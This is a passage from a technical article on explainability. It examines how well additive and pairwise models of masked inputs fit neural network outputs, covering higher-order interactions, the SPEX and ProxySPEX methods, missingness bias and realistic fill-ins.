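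$$\tfrac13(-\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + 2\delta_3), \quad \tfrac13(2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 2\delta_3), \quad \tfrac13(2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 - \delta_3).$$

Keeping one blend gives strengths of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so the output is 4/3. With two blends it is 2, and with all three it is still 3. The interaction between two blends is now 2 − 4/3 − 4/3 = −2/3. The additive model's R-squared at density 1/2 falls from 1 to 0.97, although the network has not changed.

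In the language models, the additive model left a smaller share of the variance unexplained with learned features than with random blends in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral, the shares were 0.022 with learned features and 0.120 with blends. For comparing numbers in the same model, they were 0.065 and 0.066, so the learned features had almost no advantage there. Coordinates that nobody has tried might be closer to additive than either.

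The unexplained share for features fell from the earliest to the latest layer tested in eight of nine comparisons, and the random blends showed the same pattern. In Mistral's name-copying task, for example, the share for features was 0.177 in layer 8 and 0.020 in layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama, where the share rose from 0.200 to 0.256. Features in later layers have fewer remaining layers in which to interact, whereas regions of an input pass through the whole network.

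### Components that look harmless alone

In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested internal components instead, by switching off weights in DNABERT-2, a network that learns to fill in missing pieces of DNA. The units were ten rows of weights from a few of the network's layers. Each row computes one number in a layer's output, and the researchers chose rows associated with unusually large values.

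They weakened combinations of rows and recorded the rise in the network's prediction error, or loss, on 256 stretches of human DNA. With the rows at half strength, they compared three formulas on 20 held-out combinations:

- Adding up the effects measured for each row alone gave an R-squared of −0.02, no better than always predicting the mean.
- An additive model fitted to combinations gave 0.52.
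- A model with all 45 pairs gave 0.89.

One pair of rows shows why the separate effects are so misleading. Completely removing one row raised the loss by 0.022, removing the other raised it by 0.006, and removing both raised it by 2.040. As with the two tumour spots, either row alone is nearly enough to keep the loss low. An additive model fitted to the four combinations of these rows at density 1/2 would give each row an effect of about 1.0, because removing a row adds almost nothing to the loss when the other is intact and about 2 when the other is gone. This averaging explains how a fitted additive model can do better than a sum of single effects, but the fitted model still predicts a large loss when only one row is missing.

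The exact values are uncertain because the test set had only 20 combinations. Tzanakakis and colleagues also tried 100 other random splits of the measured combinations into fitting and test sets. The central 95% of R-squared values ranged from 0.26 to 0.70 for the fitted additive model and from 0.79 to 0.96 for the pairwise model, which had the lower average absolute error in all 100 splits. Much of the pairwise model's remaining error may come from too little data, since it had to estimate 55 coefficients from only 78 combinations.

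The same researchers found a stranger interaction in the language model SmolLM2. Removing one row raised the loss by 287% and removing another raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. Adding the separate effects would therefore greatly overestimate the damage. The researchers repeated the measurement with separate code to rule out a failure to restore the weights. In the same layer, removing a second pair of rows did slightly less damage than the sum of their separate effects, and removing a third pair did more.

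### Number of units, size of change and choice of units

The cases differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause:

| Units | Inputs or components | Change | Additive R-squared | Pairwise R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 81 table columns (networks only) | Inputs | Real rows | 0.88–0.94 (three tables) | 0.91–0.99 (the other three) |
| Letters of DNA | Inputs | 10% mutated | 0.58, or 0.86 with a curve (squared correlations, one sequence) | Better than additive on 50 sequences |
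| 16 autoencoder features | Components | Removed at density 1/2 | 0.92–0.98 | About 0.99 |
| 16 steering directions | Components | Added at density 1/2 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 10 rows of DNABERT-2 | Components | Halved | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 10 rows of DNABERT-2 | Components | Removed | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The number of units does not explain the differences between the cases, since ten rows fit worse than 81 columns, but it can matter within one case. When *Behavioral Compositionality* increases the number of features from 6 to 20 in a smaller Gemma model, the additive model's unexplained share rises from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying names. More features mean more possible interactions, but the additive model still explains over 90% of the variance on both tasks.

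Smaller changes should make a smooth network look more additive. If we multiply every change by a small factor $\varepsilon$, main effects shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and pairwise interactions in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halving the change therefore cuts the interactions' variance, relative to that of the main effects, to about a quarter. In the autoencoder study, halving the removed contributions lowered the additive model's unexplained share in eight of nine settings. But in DNABERT-2 the fitted additive model did no better on halved rows than on removed ones, with a median R-squared over the 100 divisions of the data of 0.55 for halved rows and 0.56 for removed rows. Halving a row is evidently too large a change for this rule, since the interaction between the two rows that back each other up fell from 2.01 to 0.05, a factor of 38 instead of the predicted 4.

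The autoencoder study's steering experiment shows that features are not additive in every use. Steering a language model means adding chosen directions to its activations. The experiment added combinations of 16 published directions to Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, so the effect of an early direction passed through layers where others were also active. It measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions instead of a logit. Counting correct answers can itself create interactions, as with objects and backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the poor fit comes from the count and how much from the directions.

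The pairwise model still left 0.39 of the variance in accuracy unexplained. It fitted 137 coefficients to 512 combinations, and by the rough rule for sampling error, about a quarter of that 0.39 comes from too little data. For law questions alone, adding pairs raised the unexplained share from 0.77 to 0.93. Accuracy there is measured on only 100 questions, so a few changed answers can look like a complicated interaction.

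Larger units would remove some interactions, as with superpixels. In the AP-1 example, we could treat each binding site as one region and keep it intact or scramble it. The pairwise terms would then describe only how the sites work together, but we would no longer see which letters the protein needs.

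## Which higher-order interactions break a pairwise fit?

A pairwise model misses effects that arise only from three or more regions in combination. For example, the output may depend on several regions all being present (conjunction), or any one of several may be enough (redundancy). Each region may reverse the effect of the others (parity), or the output may level off as evidence accumulates (saturation). We can calculate exactly how well a pairwise model fits each of these, and the quality of the fit varies a lot.

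### Conjunction

Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, describe an automated driver that has to stop for a yield sign when a car is passing, but not when the road is empty. A single pairwise interaction covers this case. Now suppose that the output is 1 when all of $k$ regions are present, and 0 otherwise. With the centred switches for density 1/2, we can write it as

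$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} z_i = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(\tfrac12 + u_i\right), \qquad u_i = z_i - \tfrac12 .$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for each group of regions. A group of $j$ regions has a coefficient of $(1/2)^{k-j}$, and the product of its centred switches has a variance of $(1/4)^j$. Every group therefore contributes the same variance, $(1/4)^k$, whatever its size. There are $2^k - 1$ groups in total, so interactions of order $j$ account for a share of

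$$\binom{k}{j}\Big/\,(2^k-1).$$

| Regions in the conjunction | Additive R-squared | Pairwise R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

At a general density $p$, the share of order $j$ is the probability that exactly $j$ of the $k$ regions are missing, given that at least one is. The pairwise model's R-squared is the probability, under the same condition, that no more than two are missing. For eight regions, it is 0.93 at density 0.9 and 0.14 at density 1/2. A conjunction looks simple when most of the picture is visible, because removing any one of its regions lowers the output by the same amount.

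An effect that appears only when many regions are present together may hardly lower R-squared and still make the pairwise model badly wrong about the unmasked picture. Suppose that each of eight regions adds 2 to a logit, and that all eight together add another 10. The pairwise model has an R-squared of 0.96 at density 1/2, because only one mask in 256 keeps all eight regions. The unmasked picture has all eight, so its logit is 26, but the pairwise model predicts 17.4.

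### Redundancy

If any one of $k$ regions is enough for an output of 1, the output is 0 only when all of them are missing:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-z_i).$$

Redundancy is a conjunction of absences, because the output changes only when all the redundant regions are removed. The R-squared values at density 1/2 are therefore the same as in the table. At any other density, redundancy is as hard to fit as a conjunction at one minus that density, so redundancy at 0.9 is as hard as a conjunction at 0.1. For three regions, raising the density from 1/2 to 0.9 lowers the pairwise model's R-squared from 0.86 to 0.27, because all the variance then comes from the one mask in a thousand that removes all three. That variance is only 0.001, however, so the error would be negligible if the network also had larger effects.

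One photograph can contain both mechanisms. Kang and colleagues divided a picture of a dog and a basketball into 48 cells, blurred random sets of them, and recorded how likely a vision-language model was to repeat its original description, "A dog playing with a basketball." The dog and the ball interacted positively, since the description mentions both. Different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, presumably because a few of them are enough to recognise it.

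### Parity

In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each make the sentence negative on their own, but together they make it positive. An additive model cannot represent this, while a pairwise model can. With three words that each reverse the meaning, the result depends on whether the number of them is odd. For $k$ regions, an output that is 1 when an odd number are present is

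$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{k}(-2u_i).$$

For a parity function of $k$ regions, all the variance at density 1/2 comes from the interaction among all $k$, so the pairwise model's R-squared is exactly 0 when $k$ is three or more. At density 0.9 it rises to 0.94 for three regions, because most masks that remove anything remove only one region, and each of these removals changes the output in the same direction. Strict parity among many regions is probably rare in photographs, but it is a useful test for methods that search for interactions.

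### Saturation

Saturation explains why, in the earlier example, effects that add in logits interact in probabilities. If a logit starts at 0 and each region adds 3, the probability is 0.500 with no region present, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with two. The pairwise interaction is 0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.500 = −0.41. Adding a third region gives a triple interaction of 0.37.

For three regions, the four mechanisms compare as follows, with each model refitted at each density:

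| Mechanism | Additive, density 0.5 | Pairwise, density 0.5 | Additive, density 0.9 | Pairwise, density 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| Redundancy | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Saturation (probability) | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

Refitting with different fractions of the picture visible hints at why a fit is poor. If the fit improves as more of the picture becomes visible, the network probably needs regions in combination. If the fit gets worse, the regions probably duplicate each other or the output saturates.

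### How SPEX finds a few large interactions

Adding every higher-order term is impractical, since 50 regions have 19,600 triples and 230,300 quadruples. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, finds the large interactions without listing every candidate, if only a few are large. It uses the centred expansion at density 1/2, with each switch rescaled to +1 or −1.

SPEX first sorts the interactions into bins. It sets up eight master switches and connects each region to a random selection of them. A mask keeps or removes a region depending on whether an odd number of the region's switches are on. The switches have 256 settings, each of which produces one mask. A Fourier transform of the network's 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of the coefficients of all the interactions in one bin. If few interactions are large, most bins contain at most one large interaction.

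SPEX must then identify which regions form the large interaction in a bin. It chooses a set of regions and reruns the same 256 masks with those regions flipped, so that each is removed where it was kept and kept where it was removed. An interaction's coefficient changes sign if the interaction contains an odd number of the flipped regions. For example, the coefficient for regions 3 and 7 changes sign if we flip region 3 alone, but not if we flip both. Each rerun therefore gives one bit of information about which regions belong to the interaction.

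An error-correcting code of a kind long used in digital communication determines which regions to flip. In its basic form, the decoder can identify an interaction among five regions if every sign is correct, or an interaction between two regions even if three signs are wrong. The code needs 35 flips for up to 92 regions, and only 55 for almost 2,000. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of master switches. When it identifies an interaction in one set, it subtracts that interaction from the other sets' bins, which may leave another large interaction alone in its bin.

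The search still needs many runs of the network, up to 27,648 for an input with 37 to 92 regions. Kang and colleagues tested the result on new masks at density 1/2. Their networks rated film reviews, answered questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP), and answered questions about several encyclopedia articles (HotpotQA). The table gives the average R-squared over the inputs in each group. A dash marks a model that was infeasible to fit.

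| Task | Inputs | Additive | Pairwise | Highest order fitted | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 (order 4) | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.84 (order 4) | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 (order 3) | 0.67 |
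| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 |

Where Kang and colleagues could fit a pairwise model, it usually provides most of the improvement over the additive model. On HotpotQA with 32 to 63 sentences, it does slightly better than SPEX. They mention that a sparse regression on the centred terms usually fits better than their baseline regressions, so the pairwise values could probably be higher. For the longest reviews, SPEX beats the additive model by 0.12, but there is no pairwise baseline, so we don't know how much of this gain comes from groups of more than two words.

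The short HotpotQA inputs are the clearest evidence that higher-order interactions matter. A pairwise model of 15 sentences has only 121 coefficients, and Kang and colleagues had thousands of masks to fit it, so sampling error should be negligible. More than a third of the variance must therefore come from interactions among three or more sentences. Even the fourth-order model leaves 16% of the variance unexplained, although no question needs more than three sentences to answer.

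Some of that remainder may come from the network behaving erratically on prompts damaged by masking. If a network gave each mask its own random number and added it to the output, most of the resulting variance would come from interactions that each involve about half of the regions. These interactions would be real in that the network would reproduce them every time, but they would not correspond to anything in the text.

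Other large interactions are easier to interpret. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. One of the strongest interactions pushed it towards the wrong answer and involved four words, both occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

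### ProxySPEX and nested interactions

Butler and colleagues noticed that large interactions are usually nested, meaning that if three regions have a large interaction, pairs of them usually do too. The boosted decision trees in ProxySPEX suit this pattern because a tree first splits on a region that matters on its own, then on others that modify its effect. The interactions are easy to calculate from the trees. If a tree splits on region $i$, half the sum of its two branches gives the terms without $i$, and half their difference gives the terms with $i$. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the R-squared of the full set of trees, and ProxySPEX needed roughly a tenth as many network runs as SPEX for the same accuracy.

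To measure nesting, Butler and colleagues listed the largest coefficients for a set of reviews and captioned images. For each group of regions on the list, they left out one region at a time and checked whether the smaller group was also listed. On average, it was listed in more than 80% of cases. But a single region passes this test automatically if the constant is on the list, so a list dominated by main effects would also score highly. A separate score for groups of three or more regions would be more informative.

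ProxySPEX does badly when interactions are not nested. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten parity terms of five regions each, and the trees fitted it poorly. We would expect this, because at density 1/2, with enough masks to rule out chance, no split on a single region reduces the error. A pairwise model would also explain essentially none of this function at that density.

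The paper compares ProxySPEX with an additive model and with SPEX, but not with a pairwise model, so ProxySPEX's gain over the additive model doesn't show how much higher-order interactions matter. A pairwise comparison is especially relevant for CLIP, whose score contains many patch-word interactions by design. The largest CLIP inputs had 85 patches and words in total, so a sparse regression on their 3,570 pairs should be feasible.

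### Do networks use only a few AND and OR patterns?

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University make the more ambitious claim that a small number of AND and OR patterns describes what a trained network does with a given input. An AND pattern contributes its effect when all of its regions are present, and an OR pattern does so when at least one of its regions is present. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) summarise the theory in *Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation* and extend it to networks that generate pictures.

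The AND effects are the terms of the subset expansion, apart from the constant. The theory includes a theorem that their sum matches the network's output on every mask, but as we saw, this holds for any function of masks. The theory also claims that the effects are sparse, meaning that most of the $2^n$ effects are close to zero, and this claim can fail. Chen and colleagues describe sparsity as proved for networks whose outputs on masked inputs are stable, and suggest that most well-trained networks meet the conditions.

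The length of the description depends partly on which patterns we allow. If the output requires all eight regions in a group to be present, one AND term is enough. If any one of the eight is sufficient, we need 255 AND terms, each with an effect of 1 or −1, but only one OR term. Allowing both kinds of pattern therefore makes short descriptions easier to find. However, it also gives us about twice as many coefficients as masks, so infinitely many combinations match the network exactly. If a method chooses the sparsest combination, some of the sparsity comes from that choice rather than from the network.

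Kang and colleagues object that AND terms amplify noise, and report that an earlier method built on sparse AND terms failed in practice for this reason. The term for ten regions adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output contains an independent random error of 0.1 logits, the term's error is about 3.2 logits. Centred terms don't have this problem because they average over masks.

The objection also makes sparsity more meaningful when it occurs, because a network whose outputs change erratically under masking would have many large AND effects. Finding only a few is evidence that the outputs vary smoothly. But the fill-in may violate the stability condition, as the crossword pattern of grey squares probably does for ResNet-50.

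Counting near-zero effects is not enough to establish sparsity, because small effects can add up. Twelve regions have 4,095 AND effects, and 4,000 effects of 0.01 with the same sign would change the logit of the whole picture by 40. To test for sparsity, we need to keep the large effects, drop the rest and measure R-squared on masks not used in the selection. The SPEX results come from this kind of test, although they use centred terms. On reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, an average of 86 coefficients gave an R-squared of 0.73, so a small number of terms can explain much of the variance, but about a quarter was left unexplained.

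A sparse set of patterns also has to be stable. If a pattern disappears when we shift the grid slightly or replace grey with blur, it comes from the masking procedure rather than the network. Chen and colleagues cite work from the same group in which patterns with few regions carried over to other inputs better than patterns with many. They also cite a finding that patterns shared by several networks usually generalise. These results support the small patterns more than the large ones, which a pairwise model leaves out.

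### Are middle-sized contexts hard to learn?

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, also from Zhang's circle, report that networks learn "middle-order" interactions poorly. Their use of "order" is different from the usual one. They always measure the interaction between two regions, $i$ and $j$, and the order $m$ is the number of other regions that are visible at the time:

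$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\big[F(S\cup\{i,j\}) - F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S\cup\{j\}) + F(S)\big].$$

Deng and colleagues take the absolute value of this average and average it over pairs and inputs. The resulting strength is high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the other regions are visible, and much lower when about half are. They found this U-shape in networks for images, 3D shapes, text and tables. In image networks, it appeared early in training.

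If a pairwise model were exact, the interaction between two regions would be the same in every context, and the curve would be flat. The U-shape is therefore good evidence that the networks have higher-order interactions. It is weaker evidence that certain interactions are hard for networks to learn, because averaging over contexts can produce the same shape.

In the earlier example of majority voting, the interaction between two regions changes from 1 to −1 when the third is present. If these three regions are part of a picture with $n$ regions, the average over contexts of size $m$ is

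$$1 - \frac{2m}{n-2}.$$

The absolute value of the average interaction falls from 1 to 0 at middle context sizes and rises back to 1, although the function is simple. A network with independent random outputs would also produce a U-shape, because its interactions cancel more completely when averaged over more contexts. With 16 regions, there is one context of size 0 but 3,432 of size 7, so the average interaction would be about 59 times weaker at size 7 than at size 0.

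Deng and colleagues offer a similar argument about training. They divide each update of the network's weights into parts that belong to interactions at different context sizes. Assuming that the relevant gradients average to zero, they derive a learning strength proportional to

$$\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}.$$

We would expect a square root from averaging unrelated gradients. But two contexts that differ in only one region probably have similar gradients, so the cancellation should be weaker than the formula predicts. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace the number of regions with a much smaller "effective" dimension. This is plausible for images with redundant content, but because the dimension is adjustable, the match is a weaker test of the formula.

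The networks can learn interactions in middle-sized contexts if the training loss encourages them. When Deng and colleagues added a loss term that did this, interaction strength peaked in middle-sized contexts. In a related experiment on census data, they suppressed interactions in nearly complete contexts, and accuracy on inputs altered to mislead the network rose from 38.2% to 42.4%. Suppressing interactions in small contexts instead lowered that accuracy to 7.3%.

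The shape of the curve matters more for a pairwise fit than its cause. With many regions, almost all masks at density 1/2 leave about half of the other regions visible, and the average interaction is weakest there. The fitted pairwise terms will therefore tend to be smaller than the interactions in the nearly complete picture. If we want to explain that picture, fitting at a higher density is safer.

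### Three ways to repair the fit

Of the remedies, changing the output scale takes the least computation, because we can convert recorded probabilities to logits without running the network again. If the logits still level off, we can pass the additive sum through a learned curve, as SQUID does. A better fit does not prove that saturation was the cause, because a curve can also represent a conjunction or a redundancy when every region has equal weight and the sum depends only on how many regions are present.

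A single rising curve applied to a sum of region effects cannot fit redundancy that occurs in separate groups. Suppose the output gains 1 if at least one of two eyes is present, and another 1 if at least one of two ears is present. An eye and an ear together give 2, but two eyes or two ears give only 1. The left eye and left ear therefore need a larger sum than the two ears, so the left eye must have a larger effect than the right ear. But the right eye and right ear also need a larger sum than the two eyes, so the right ear must have a larger effect than the left eye, which is a contradiction.

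Merging regions can remove the higher-order interactions. If we merge the eyes into one region and the ears into another, the output becomes additive. Merging the four regions of a conjunction into two pairs makes a pairwise model exact. However, we then no longer see what the individual parts do, as when a whole DNA binding site is treated as one region. Merging is also less natural when the parts are far apart, such as a bird's bill and tail.

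Merging improves the fit partly because it makes the test easier. For the four-region conjunction, the original pairwise model has an R-squared of 0.67 on masks of the four regions. The same model, without refitting, scores 0.81 on masks that keep or remove each merged pair together. Only the rise from 0.81 to 1 is due to the new formula. This comparison is easy on a real network, because a formula for small regions can also predict the output when those regions are removed in blocks.

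Adding selected larger terms keeps the original regions and scale, but we have to find the right terms. Lerman and colleagues start with the strongest small interactions and extend them one feature at a time, since an interaction among several features can exist only if all the smaller ones inside it do. This holds for the function as a whole, but a smaller interaction can be zero at the point where we measure it. In the product $xyz$, for instance, $x$ and $y$ do not interact when $z$ is 0. Lerman and colleagues measure interactions with derivatives, which capture only small changes and may miss what happens when a whole region disappears.

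Testing pairs in several contexts makes such misses less likely, and SPEX can find a group without first finding smaller groups within it. But Kang and colleagues set up SPEX's code for groups of up to about five regions, so it could easily miss a conjunction of eight. If the formula fits well on random masks but poorly on the whole picture, such a conjunction is a likely cause. Removing regions from the whole picture one or two at a time would then be more informative than drawing more masks at density 1/2.

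## Why does the fit fail on inputs unlike those it was fitted to?

A formula fitted to photographs with grey squares may mostly describe how the network responds to grey squares, because the network's training data contained nothing like these photographs. The formula can also fail on inputs unlike those it was fitted to, such as pictures from another camera or familiar regions in new combinations. It is difficult to avoid both failures. Realistic inputs resemble the training data, but they seldom separate regions that normally occur together, and we can't learn what each region does without separating them.

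### Masked pictures that are new to the network

A high R-squared does not rule out the first failure. Suppose a picture has 50 regions, one of which shows a fish and adds 4 to the logit for "tench". Suppose every grey square lowers this logit by 0.2, wherever it is. The additive model fits perfectly, with an effect of 4.2 for the fish and 0.2 for each of the other 49 regions. Those 49 effects add up to 9.8, more than twice the effect of the fish, although the network ignores what the 49 regions show.

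*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of distortion missingness bias. The researchers blacked out random 16-pixel squares in ImageNet pictures. With half of each picture gone, ResNet-50's labels were concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. After they removed a quarter of the picture, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones.

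With a vision transformer, ViT-S, Jain and colleagues could omit patches instead of covering them with black squares. ViT-S kept its original label much longer, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. An incomplete set of patches is still unusual for a network trained on whole pictures, but it evidently disrupts the network less than black squares do.

The bias also makes region effects depend on an arbitrary choice of colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill-in colours and compared the top-ranked squares for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. (For ViT-S they agreed perfectly, but only because leaving out a patch involves no colour.)

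A common check on an explanation is to remove the regions it ranks highest and see how quickly the label changes. On ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a ranking computed for a different network, or even a random one. On ViT-S, the network's own ranking changed the labels fastest. The check uses masked pictures too, so it has the same bias as the explanation.

The shape of the hole matters as well as its colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that the shape can reveal what we removed, since cutting out a dog along its outline leaves a dog-shaped hole.

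### Why an unfamiliar input matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a network's output on an unfamiliar input depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect, such as the random numbers from which training started. They accept that for any one trained network there is nothing to correct, because the formula records how the output changed when we replaced part of the input.

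One example is a network that rates the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a marker for missing text, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so those data did not determine the network's output for it. Suppose "superb" has a logit of 3 and "adequate" a logit of 1, and a word's effect is its logit minus the marker's. If the marker's logit is 0, the effects are 3 and 1, but if it is 2, the effect of "adequate" becomes −1. Two training runs could differ in this way and still agree on every real word.

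Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two language networks, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies for each task, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and used accuracy as a rough measure of how familiar the resulting inputs were to the network. Accuracy was highest when they inserted the marker or prevented the network from attending to the removed words. Setting a word's internal representation to zero gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than inserting the marker.

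The matched fill-in, which averages the predictions over words that a language model proposes for the gaps, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising because, with a perfect language model and a perfect classifier, the average would be the best possible prediction from the remaining words. The proposed words, the classifier's response to them, or both must have been poor.

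The most effective remedy was to train models on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training input with most of its words removed. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. Jain and colleagues likewise reduced the bias in ResNets by training them on pictures with half the patches missing.

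Retraining also changed the explanations. In one test, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve the network's confidence in its answer. With the best sets they found, an ordinary BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another lost no confidence, while the retrained version lost about 15 points. The ordinary network looked easier to explain partly because it is overconfident on strange inputs.

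Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a retrained network is only a stand-in for the original. The objection is serious if the original stays in use, but not if the retrained network replaces it. They also say that retraining takes a lot of computation and may be infeasible if the masks vary a lot in shape.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that needs less computation. They leave the network unchanged and train only a linear layer on its outputs. They report that this consistently reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and matched or outperformed methods that need more computation. The layer might, for example, add the "crossword" logit to the "tench" logit, which would remove the distortion if grey squares raise the first by exactly as much as they lower the second. But a linear layer cannot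 recover content that the network's earlier layers have lost, and the explanation then describes the corrected network rather than the original.

### Realistic fill-ins mix in the data's correlations

Replacing parts of an input with content from other inputs avoids grey squares, but the combinations can be just as strange. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows this with artificial data points that have 20 features each. In an ordinary point, the features are all near 0 or all near 1. In an outlier, the first five are on the opposite side from the rest. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, so the first five features should have the largest effects. When values were pasted in from other points, the explanation failed to show this for a quarter of the outliers with little noise and two thirds with more. Using values matched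 to the rest of the point caused far fewer errors. Pasting creates outliers because putting some values near 1 into a point near 0 breaks the pattern.

For photographs, a matched fill-in needs a generative network. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) use one in LIME and report that the altered pictures are closer to real photographs and that the explanations improve. But Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that if we remove a dog's snout, the generator may paint it back in. The snout would then seem unimportant even if the network relies on it heavily.

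The results may also reflect the biases of the generator that fills the removed regions. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to find out which ones affect the descriptions given by people and by 19 vision-language models. The main gap between models and people persisted when a second generator of a different type filled the regions. This check is useful, but two generators trained on similar photographs may share biases.

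Even a perfect generator would not settle the matter, because a matched fill-in changes the question. Suppose a network's logit is 1 for any picture with a runway and 0 for any other, and the network ignores aircraft. Half of the pictures in the dataset show an aircraft on a runway, and the other half show neither. For a picture that shows both, the three fill-ins give these logits:

| Regions kept | Grey | From other inputs | Matched |
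|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aircraft only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Runway only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When removed regions are filled with grey or with content from other inputs, the aircraft has no effect and the additive model is exact. With the matched fill-in, keeping the aircraft raises the logit from 0.5 to 1, because the generator puts a runway under it. Keeping the runway does the same, and keeping both adds nothing more, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The pictures are now realistic and the network still has no interactions, but the additive model's R-squared at density 1/2 falls from 1 to 0.67 because the formula also has to describe the correlations in the data.

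Defenders of fixed fill-ins make the same point about effects. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), some researchers find it paradoxical that a feature the function never uses can receive credit, while others welcome this because it reveals indirect influence.

Two results from Frye and colleagues show how much a matched fill-in describes the data rather than the network. They prove that, for a perfectly accurate network, the matched fill-in gives the true probability of the label given the kept features. Any two perfectly accurate networks would therefore have the same explanation, even if they worked differently. They also trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of the ten features, and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. These improvements agreed with the matched explanation of a single fixed model.

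In another experiment, on discrimination, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on the column for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Explanations computed with values pasted from other people showed zero effect of sex in the fine-tuned network, but those computed with matched values were similar for the two networks.

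Frye and colleagues consider the zero misleading, since a developer could hide a network's bias this way. But the zero may accurately describe the function if the fine-tuned network now relies on other columns correlated with sex. An auditor who wants to know whether the predictions carry information about sex needs the matched values, while an engineer who wants to know what happens when the sex column changes needs the unmatched ones.

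*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) likewise concludes that the right choice depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends fixed or pasted values for debugging and matched values for measuring predictive importance. It also describes a compromise that replaces features independently but uses only realistic combinations. This compromise would not help in the runway example, because no realistic picture separates the aircraft from the runway.

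I would use a fixed or pasted fill-in for a formula meant to approximate the network, but only after checking that the network still gives sensible outputs for the filled-in inputs.

### Regions that always occur together

The second failure occurs because several formulas can fit the same data equally well, as with the coastal pictures. It does not depend on how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if their respective regions are present and 0 if they are absent, and suppose the two regions are always both present or both absent in the fitting set. If the network's output is 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is, each of the four formulas below has an R-squared of 1 on that set. The last two columns give the R-squared on all four combinations of $a$ and $b$, equally weighted, if the network computes $ab$ or $a$.

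| Formula | Prediction for a = 1, b = 0 | R-squared if the network computes ab | R-squared if the network computes a |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| b | 0 | −0.33 | −1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Holding out part of the data or collecting more from the same source does not help, because $a$ and $b$ occur together in that data too. Frye and colleagues give the general rule that if an expression in the features, such as $b - a$, is zero on all the data, we can add any multiple of it to a formula without changing the predictions on that data. For example, $(a+b)/2$ is $a$ plus half of $b - a$.

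A few exceptions in the data barely change R-squared. Suppose 49.5% of pictures show both $a$ and $b$, 49.5% show neither, 0.5% show only $a$, and 0.5% show only $b$. If the network computes $ab$, the formula $a$ is wrong on every picture that shows only $a$, but its R-squared is still 0.98 because those pictures are so rare.

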